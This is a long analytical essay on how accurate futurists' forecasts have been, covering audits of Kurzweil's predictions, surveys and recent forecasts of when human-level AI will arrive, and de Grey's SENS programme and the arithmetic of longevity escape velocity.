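In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019. A group of 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and most rated the whole list. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true and 52 per cent plainly false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false.

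The lowest score comes from the programmer Dan Luu, who in 2022 checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts for dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu worked alone and took each forecast literally. Near misses counted as wrong, and a forecast that joined two claims with "and" counted as correct only if both were true. Luu judged four of 59 forecasts correct, or seven of 62 with some arguable cases included.

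| Scorers | What they scored | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 forecasts for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 forecasts for 1985–2019 | 7% | 93% |

The remaining predictions were partially correct or impossible to decide. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the call for volunteers, one reader quoted a statement about employees' own learning and asked what Kurzweil was talking about.

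### How the rules produce the score

In one of his forecasts for 2009, Kurzweil wrote "Cables are disappearing" and predicted that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-distance wireless. He marked the forecast correct, pointing out that he had not said the cables would be gone. Armstrong rated it weakly true in a small trial of his own before he recruited the nine volunteers, although his office was full of cables. A reader of that trial called the forecast false, because wired mice, displays and printers were still more common than wireless ones. Luu also marked it wrong and added that cables had not come close to disappearing even in 2022. The volunteers had to decide what "disappearing" would have meant to someone in 1999, and under their instructions anything from "weakly true" to "false" seems defensible.

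These people disagreed about whether "disappearing" meant that cables were becoming less common or were already gone, but hardly about how many cables there were. Kurzweil's phrasing often leaves this kind of question open. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) makes this complaint about his 2005 statement that "by 2010 computers will disappear", by which he meant that small processors would be built into other things.

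Splitting forecasts into parts can also change the score. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel by 2009, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers, commenting on the results in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked the first statement false and the second true. This gave Kurzweil one hit out of two, even though his main prediction had failed. The score can also mislead when forecasts depend on each other. A forecaster who makes ten predictions that all assume faster chips will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong, so ten hits are much weaker evidence than they appear.

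Luu mainly objects that Armstrong pooled all the volunteers' marks. Averaging the marks for each statement and then rounding leaves only 3 of the 105 statements for 2019 rated "true", or 3 per cent instead of 12. But averaging also shrinks the "false" group, to 32 statements by Luu's count (about 30 per cent instead of 52), because it pulls every disputed statement towards the middle of the scale. The pooled figures are a sensible measure of roughly how likely a typical assessor is to call a typical forecast true.

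The auditors also made mistakes. Luu thought that Armstrong had marked all 172 statements for 2009 himself, but a volunteer had done it. Armstrong's 2014 paper repeats an earlier finding that experts predict the arrival of AI no better than other people. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala accept. Neither mistake changes the scores in the table.

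A more serious problem is that nobody has a good baseline for these scores. Armstrong considers even 30 per cent much better than chance, since a detailed forecast can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. That is probably right, but other forecasters are a more useful comparison than chance. On Luu's strict reading, Kurzweil scored 7 per cent and two other futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, scored 3 and 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's score looks ordinary for the profession. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored about 50 per cent on nine forecasts from 2004. But Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, and most of those forecasts looked only five to ten years ahead, within Yegge's own field.

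Luu found that Kurzweil's correct forecasts tended to be the dull ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse before 2019. If the correct forecasts were mostly safe and the wrong ones mostly bold, the percentage he got right overall is a poor guide to the reliability of his bold forecasts, which include the singularity.

### Computing did better than biology

The totals mix all subjects together, but the individual verdicts show fairly clearly that Kurzweil did best on the raw power of computers. He expected a $1,000 machine to perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009. Even Luu concedes that this was technically true, while objecting that peak speed is a poor measure of a computer. Kurzweil also expected the top supercomputer to reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine was still nearly eight times slower than that, but IBM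 was building one that fast for 2012, which made the forecast three years late, a small error for one from the 1990s.

Kurzweil's software forecasts mostly came true late. He expected translating telephones in the early 2000s and expected people to be dictating most of their text by 2009. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in 2020 that speech recognition and conversational translation had only recently started to work, and that few people in 1999 would have predicted them from the methods of the time. Two years later Luu still called machine translation of speech "comically bad", so the scorers disagreed about the facts as well as the scoring rules. Luu also marked as false the forecast that creative computers would be making art and music in all fields by 2019. Within a few years, millions of people were using programs that produce pictures, songs and prose on request.

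The same reader thought Kurzweil's worst errors were about hardware (meaning new kinds of device, not the price of computing) and biology. Kurzweil expected computers to be made mainly of three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but they are still made of silicon. Slashdot lists as false his forecast that virtual reality would provide a widely available and fully convincing "all-enveloping tactile environment".

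The errors are larger in medicine, and they start with the data. According to Luu, Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019. Two years later he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a full year annually within ten years, a date he has since postponed. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up by preventing early deaths, which is little evidence that the oldest people will live longer. Luu also points out that life expectancy plotted since 1950 is close to a straight line or flattens slightly. Kurzweil usually insists on plotting the data, and if he had done so here, he would have had reason not to expect explosive growth.

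In 1995 seven transhumanists from the Extropian movement, including Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular machines, and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite biological lifespans. They also estimated when there would be machines that consume asteroids and reproduce. Neither exists in 2026, so any estimate of an earlier date was wrong, and any later one cannot be tested yet.

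The difference between the subjects makes sense, because a company can test a new program in an afternoon and copy it to a million customers the next day. Testing whether a drug lengthens life means waiting to see how long patients live, and a new chip material has to beat silicon, which manufacturers have spent decades improving. It is too early to judge Kurzweil's forecast of mind uploading, which he dates to the 2040s.

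### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. By 2023, nobody had built a superhuman intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model of that year, could write fluently about almost anything, but at programming even the best models were reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

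Vinge's forecast could still prove correct, because he wrote of "the means", and the chips and training methods of 2023 may turn out to have been sufficient. But a forecast that people can only confirm long after its date isn't worth much. His other statement, that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, is more useful because it gives a date for the arrival itself. That forecast has four years left.

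Vinge's 1993 forecast that machines would surpass human intelligence within thirty years looks much less far-fetched now than it did in 2023, given how much programming and AI research the models of 2026 already do. Still, no model is better than people across the whole range of mental work, as Vinge described. If one arrives in 2029, his forecast would be wrong under Luu's rules and probably essentially correct under Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's more lenient rules seem better here, because six years is a modest error on a forecast that most people in 1993 would have dismissed.

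Two earlier forecasts have already proved wrong by decades. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built before 2000. Armstrong and colleagues also cite Alan Turing's estimate that machines would pass his test 30 per cent of the time by 2000.

### The sceptics' record

People who doubt such forecasts can be wrong too, though they often avoid giving dates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 paper, *Alchemy and AI*, much of which Armstrong and colleagues find remarkably accurate. Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, as it did, and saw that computers would have great difficulty with ambiguous language and recognizing objects. AI researchers had reasons to ignore him because he had no background in their field, but they would have done better to listen.

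Dreyfus wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought that in the long run people would have to consider non-digital automata. He was right about the difficulties but wrong to conclude that nobody would overcome them. Digital computers now play chess better than any human and have won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the language models of the 2020s handle the ambiguity that he thought would stop them.

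The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) has made much more exact forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables with 43 entries on self-driving cars, AI and space travel. The dates ran to 2050, and he promised to score the entries every year. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. After the first year he had five correct and none wrong.

That perfect start was due in good part to the scoring rules. Brooks marks "no earlier than 2019" as correct as soon as 2018 ends without the event, even if it never happens. He reserved pale blue for such events if they still hadn't happened years later. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if progress is faster than predicted, while Kurzweil's forecasts usually fail only if it is slower. One of the five successes was a forecast that academics would begin to discuss the limits of deep learning by 2017, but Brooks made it on the first day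 of 2018 and noted that this was already happening.

Brooks's longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened such a service to the general public in San Francisco in 2024, eight years before his earliest date. He was too optimistic about human spaceflight, expecting two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022. SpaceX did so in 2020, but Boeing did not until 2024.

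Brooks also expected that no laboratory would, before 2023, demonstrate a conversational program that keeps long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Whether it met his description depends on what "long-term" means, so this forecast, like the one about disappearing cables, is hard to score. Most of his forecasts about robots are still untested, including his prediction that a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog will not appear before 2048.

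Brooks deserves credit for writing forecasts that other people can check and leaving the original text unedited. But his taxi error is the same kind of mistake he finds in enthusiasts, in the opposite direction. The rule "later than the optimists think" would have worked well for virtual reality and life extension, but badly for language models.

### What this says about 2045

The scored forecasts looked ten or twenty years ahead, while Kurzweil made his forecast for 2045 forty years ahead. His score with Armstrong's volunteers fell from 42 per cent at ten years to 24 per cent at twenty. Different assessors scored different statements, so the two scores don't measure how fast his accuracy declines, but they give no reason to expect him to be as accurate at forty years.

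The singularity also depends on several developments. If it requires cheap computing, software that makes full use of it, and a safe way to connect it to human brains, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance, the chance of getting all three is only 34 per cent. Kurzweil's good record of forecasting cheap computing is little evidence that a safe way to connect it to brains will be found.

Armstrong and colleagues similarly distinguish Kurzweil's trends in computing from the wider "law" of acceleration that he builds on them. They test both by imagining small changes to history. If the ancient Greeks had started a small industrial revolution, or a second Black Death had struck Europe before the Renaissance, the dates of technological change would have moved by centuries, which is difficult to reconcile with a law that fixes the pace of evolution and technology. But it is hard to think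 of a small change in the past fifty years that would have stopped computers from getting cheaper. They conclude that people should trust his model of computing more than his judgement, especially as his scores for his own forecasts suggest that he learns little from his misses.

Some readers of the 2019 audit suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but ten years early, or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Applied to his 2005 forecast, the first correction moves the singularity to 2055 and the second to 2085, both still within this century. Neither correction fits the whole record. Machine-made art and fluent conversation with computers arrived only a few years after 2019, so doubling the wait would have been far too pessimistic. Life expectancy has been rising by a fraction of a year per year, with no sign of the acceleration he predicted, so a ten-year delay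 would be far too short.

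## What surveys and current forecasts say about dates

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI for 2029. For most of that time, AI researchers who answered surveys expected it decades later. Their forecasts have since moved much of the way towards 2029, and some prominent forecasters now expect it sooner than that. This agreement is hard to weigh as evidence because the forecasters mean different things by human-level AI and many of them have read the same books.

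### Fifty years of asking researchers

In an early poll published in 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Most did not expect this by 2014. By contrast, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The field's reputation for wild early optimism comes mostly from a few people like Simon who chose to announce a date. Michie's poll covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980.

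*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people contacted in 2012 and 2013, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that such a machine would exist by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Respondents gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of following within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty.

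The largest series comes from AI Impacts, whose page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts uses the same phrase as Müller and Bostrom but defines it more strictly, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable.

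| Survey | Respondents | Even odds: every task | Even odds: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 survey is the newest, although AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The biggest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, probably mainly because ChatGPT appeared in between. But AI Impacts also widened its sample from two venues to six, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the drop.

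All these forecasts assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) states this assumption explicitly, and the assumption matters more now that many people want governments or companies to slow AI down.

LEAP, a more recent panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, combines experts with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, eight years later than the AI Impacts date. LEAP's definition requires an AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human. Because it excludes all manual labour, it is easier to meet in this respect than the AI Impacts definition, so definitions don't explain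 all the disagreement.

### Why the medians are fragile

The dates in the table's two right-hand columns are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could take over every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the 2024 survey it is 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the question about occupations comes after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may make respondents think of obstacles that "every task" does not bring to mind.

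Whether AI researchers agree with Kurzweil therefore depends on which question one quotes, because one yields a date three years before his predicted date for the singularity and the other yields a date more than fifty years after it.

The form of the question also affects the dates people give. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the probability reaches 50 per cent, and others for the probability after a fixed number of years. The two should be equivalent, but the fixed-years version tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts acknowledges this in its *FAQ* on method and explains that it keeps every version and reports the differences. That is the right policy, but news stories usually quote one number.

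Even that number is very uncertain. The combined forecast from 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance of machines that can do every task by 2047, and a 10 per cent chance by 2027. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of answers, with very high confidence that this would be an improvement. It also recommends combining the questions about tasks and occupations, but with only moderate confidence. Combining them would stop people from choosing the date they like, though it would also average two contradictory answers.

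People who find AI exciting or alarming may be more likely to answer surveys about it. For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them. In 2023 it looked up demographic details of non-respondents and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but this can't show whether the people who ignored the email had different views about AI.

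Sampling published authors can also bias the results in the other direction, toward later dates. The leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so the sample probably contains too few of their researchers, who have seen the strongest models and tend to expect human-level AI early.

But those researchers are not a neutral sample either. Few people would spend a career on human-level AI if they thought it was two hundred years away. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040, while a group drawn from the hundred most-cited AI authors gave 2050. The conference participants may have chosen the field because they already expected early success, or they may have learned something in it that other researchers had missed. The survey results fit either explanation. Company leaders have another reason to give early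 dates, because they need investors.

### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

Results from the past two years are a reason not to discount the enthusiasts' forecasts, despite these biases. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts.

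Todd expected faster progress than most people did, yet AI improved faster than he predicted on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI had already reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 per cent in September 2026. Most forecasters also expected AI to manage three-hour programming tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

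The least accurate forecast comes from the same AI Impacts survey that produced the date of 2042. In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey's two dates were also inconsistent, since a machine that can do every task in 2042 would not need another twelve years to solve a mathematics problem.

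This is a good reason to treat 2042 as too late, at least for mental work, but it doesn't show by how much. Todd's comparison is short and mostly covers tests and revenue, where progress has been fastest. A model can get a near-perfect score on a mathematics test without being able to run a laboratory or look after a patient. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

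### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed recent forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

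The main new evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They then extended several trends, including the speed-up that employees report and the share of research tasks done by machines, and got dates for the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods are less independent than their agreement suggests, because most of them use data from one company over a short period. An error in that data could move all the dates together.

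The group's forecasts have also moved later and then earlier within a year. When it published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, it treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. At the end of 2025, its revised model put superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported, and Kokotajlo spoke of "around 2030". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers.

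In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they admitted a serious weakness in their original method, which relied on the length of programming task that AI can complete. Nobody knows what length, if any, would show that AI can replace a programmer.

This group moved its dates by several years in each direction between April 2025 and November 2026. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, so the revisions are to the group's credit, but the dates could easily move that far again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

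Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier, according to Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). The forecasting group Sentinel, for example, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, by which he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

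Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis defines AGI more strictly than Legg does. *"It's Soon"* (2026), a Free Press Journal article, reports that he expects AGI within two to three years and means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested a test that hardly any human could pass, in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

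| Forecaster | Made in | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Even odds by 2042 |
| LEAP panel | Spring 2026 | AI above top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work | Median 2050 |
| Demis Hassabis | Oct 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
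| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Nov 2026 | Typical human mental abilities | 65% before 2028 |

Some forecasters don't define their terms. Lee complains that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* just predicts "AGI 2027". Benaich does grade his predictions every year, though, and will have to grade this one. He counted two of his ten predictions for the previous year as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

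The dates in the table also differ from those in wider reviews. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found in spring 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. Opinion in 2026 therefore fell into at least three clusters: the late 2020s among leading laboratories and some specialist forecasters, the 2030s among markets and modellers, and the 2040s or later in broad surveys. Kurzweil's date of 2029 used to be earlier than nearly all of these groups' forecasts and now falls in the first cluster.

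### From human-level AI to a singularity, or a longer life

Kurzweil puts the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI, and a person can expect human-level AI without expecting a singularity. Forecasters disagree about what follows human-level AI at least as much as about when it will arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers asked forecasters how likely AI was to compress six years of progress, such as that from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median estimate was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Forecasters raised their estimate, but only to 18 per cent, for a future in which AI beats human researchers on month-long projects.

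Economists are more cautious still. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. When asked to imagine rapid AI progress by 2030, only the people working in the AI industry expected economic growth above 4 per cent a year. That would be excellent growth for a rich country, but far short of the transformation that "singularity" suggests. The economists may be wrong, since they have no past example of machines that can do research, but their answers show that people can expect very capable AI without expecting a singularity.

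Scott Alexander, whose blog has influenced many people who write about AI, separates the date when AI could do most knowledge work from the date when it will. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He gives only a 50 per cent chance that AI will actually be doing even half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. Companies first have to adopt the technology, regulators have to permit it, and somebody has to adapt it to each kind of work.

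Medicine faces all of these delays as well as the biological ones. None of the forecasts in the table gives a date for reversing ageing or uploading minds, and neither does a surveyed researcher who expects human-level AI in 2042. A separate survey of neuroscientists addresses mind uploading more directly. A person who hopes to live to 2045 and then indefinitely can cite the new forecasts for the AI, but needs other evidence for reversing ageing or uploading minds.

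### Transhumanists, and people who have read them

Transhumanists don't all share Kurzweil's dates either. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members several times in the 2000s, but the more useful dates come from LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, where readers discuss AI, rationality and often cryonics. Alexander ran its community survey in 2011 and published the answers of 1,090 readers as *2011 Survey Results*. Their median date for the singularity was 2080, compared with 2067 in 2009, and the middle half of the 2011 answers ran from 2050 to 2150.

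Not every LessWrong reader is a transhumanist, but the survey's respondents were unusually close to the movement. About 4 per cent had signed up for cryonics, and more than half were considering it. Yet their median date was 2080, which is 35 years later than Kurzweil's and 45 years later than the "most common guess" of the Extropians. Half the respondents were 25 or younger, so a typical one would have been in their nineties by then. The dates that made the movement famous seem to have come from its most confident members, much as Simon's prediction came to represent a whole generation of AI researchers.

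Transhumanists and outside experts are also hard to separate. Bostrom, who helped write the survey published in 2016, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. The named experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of conscious machines, include Anders Sandberg, a long-standing transhumanist, and Chalmers, who set out the argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise. They are well qualified to answer, but their answers are not opinion from outside the debate.

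The founders of DeepMind have similar connections. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he first formed his views about AI timelines around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference Kurzweil helped found. Legg's forecast is now close to Kurzweil's, but the two are not fully independent.

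Fisher and Severini argue that this influence is general. They say that the Singularitarian movement fell out of fashion, but that many technical experts kept its assumptions about how technology develops while avoiding its language. They also doubt that technical knowledge can resolve experts' disagreements, which depend heavily on beliefs about history and the pace of technological change. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, has attributed his worry about AI partly to being "mildly depressed".

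This makes the agreement among the best-known forecasters weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. But influence alone poorly explains the results of the broad surveys. Kurzweil's books were widely available in 2016, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller, yet the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that year gave 2061 as the date for machines that can do every task. Researchers brought their date forward most sharply after language models improved, while Kurzweil's date did not change. If they had simply absorbed the movement's beliefs, the shift would probably have started sooner and been more gradual.

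The surveys give Kurzweil some real support on human-level AI, mainly because the people whose forecasts moved towards his were reacting to machines that anyone can test. They give him much less support on the singularity and almost none on ageing. They also show that people can forecast an early date without hoping to gain from it. Kokotajlo, whom Zvi quotes, wrote that the prospect of an intelligence explosion in 2027 left him "scared, sad, and angry".

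## Evidence from biology on reversing ageing

De Grey thinks doctors can reverse ageing without fully understanding it. The chemistry that keeps a body alive also damages it, but the damage does little harm until a lot has built up. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) proposes leaving the chemistry alone and repairing the damage periodically. De Grey calls this programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS) and sorts the damage into seven kinds.

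| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells that die and are not replaced | Stem cells and growth factors |
| Senescent cells, which no longer divide but refuse to die | Drugs or genes that kill them |
| Mutations that lead to cancer | Removing cells' ability to rebuild telomeres, the chromosome tips that shorten at each division |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy | Backup copies of the genes in the cell nucleus |
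| Waste inside cells | Enzymes borrowed from microbes |
| Waste between cells, such as the plaques of Alzheimer's disease | Vaccines that make the immune system clear it |
| Cross-links that stiffen tissue such as artery walls | Drugs that break the links |

Some of these proposals are ordinary medical research. The cancer proposal is far more drastic. Stem cells, like cancer cells, need to rebuild their telomeres, so if treatment blocked this, doctors would have to keep replenishing the stem cells in a patient's blood, skin and gut for life.

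The repairs don't have to be perfect. Suppose damage builds up at one unit a year and becomes dangerous at 60 units. A treatment at age 60 that removes half of every kind of damage leaves 30 units, so the patient has 30 years until the next treatment, and repeating this every 30 years would work indefinitely. But if a third of the damage is of a kind that the treatment can't remove, that third alone reaches 60 units at age 180, and the patient needs treatment more and more often before then. An incomplete list of the kinds of damage is therefore good enough for a few extra decades, but an indefinite lifespan is possible only if the list is complete or researchers find the missing kinds in time.

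De Grey was less definite about dates than his reputation suggests. He wrote in 2004 that effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and could be 100 years away, a range of 2029 to 2104.

Many biologists prefer a rival to de Grey's framework, the "hallmarks of ageing". *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025) compares the two. A process counts as a hallmark only if it appears in normal ageing, making it worse speeds ageing up, and easing it slows ageing down. De Grey's supporters ask for less evidence that an intervention works, and they tend to blame missing evidence on a lack of funding. Other critics doubt that damage to cells is the main cause of ageing. If they are right, repairing it might help less than de Grey expects.

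### The *Technology Review* challenge

The best-known attempt to settle whether SENS deserved attention began in February 2005, when Jason Pontin, the editor of the MIT-owned magazine *Technology Review*, attacked de Grey's ideas in an editorial. De Grey replied in a letter to the magazine that the editorial was "almost comically ad hominem". Later that year the magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had helped to create, offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate".

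Five teams entered and three met the terms. Their submissions appeared with de Grey's rebuttals in June 2006, and the verdict came on 11 July, according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. The five judges included the geneticist Craig Venter, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. They decided that nobody had won. According to Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*, Myhrvold placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas", and Venter thought its proponents had not made a compelling case either. The judges unanimously found the entry by the biogerontologist Preston Estep and his colleagues the most eloquent, but criticised the team for name-calling. The magazine still paid its half of the prize to Estep's team, and the foundation objected that losers should get nothing.

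Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, rejected the verdict. He wrote that the judges knew little about ageing research and had ignored the evidence that de Grey misrepresented other people's work. One example was epimutations, which are changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence. De Grey held that these hardly matter in ageing except through cancer, and cited mouse data in which their increase seemed to slow with age. Estep replied that the slowdown appears only in the experiment's mutant mice, and that in the normal mice epimutations kept increasing at every age in both tissues tested.

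The result was a win for de Grey only in a narrow sense, though his supporters sometimes treat it as a win outright. Critics had to show that his plan was not worth discussing, when nobody had yet tested it as a whole and parts of it were respectable science. Estep himself called that task extremely difficult. The verdict left SENS unproven, and the dispute over epimutations mattered more than the prize.

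### What escape velocity requires

The arithmetic of escape velocity doesn't depend on SENS and applies to any treatment. A 60-year-old in a rich country can typically expect to live another 24 years. Each calendar year reduces this by one year, and medicine adds some of it back.

| Age | Medicine adds 0.2 years per year | 0.8 years per year | 1.2 years per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
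| 70 | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| 80 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 90 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| 100 | – | 16 | 32 |

A 60-year-old with 24 years left would run out of years at 90 if each calendar year added 0.2 years to their life expectancy. At a yearly gain of 0.8, still below the escape velocity of one, they would run out at 180, and at 1.2 they never would. For gains below one, the time left is 24 divided by one minus the yearly gain, so most of the benefit comes as the gain approaches one. Raising the gain from zero to 0.2 adds six years, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 60.

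The timing matters as much as the rate. If medicine adds 0.2 years per year for two decades and then suddenly 1.2, the person in the table is 80 when the change comes and has eight years left, so a change ten years later would be too late. Even the 80-year-old may not benefit much. De Grey expects that people who get the treatments only just in time will spend many years frail and at high risk of death. He thinks most of them would outlive their parents by 20 or 30 years at best.

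The table subtracts a full year of remaining life expectancy for each year a person lives. Because life expectancy is an average over people who die at different ages, someone who survives a year loses less than a year of it, so the table slightly underestimates how long survivors have left. De Grey avoids this problem by using death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine cuts the risk at every age by 10 per cent a year, a person's risk stays roughly constant as they get older.

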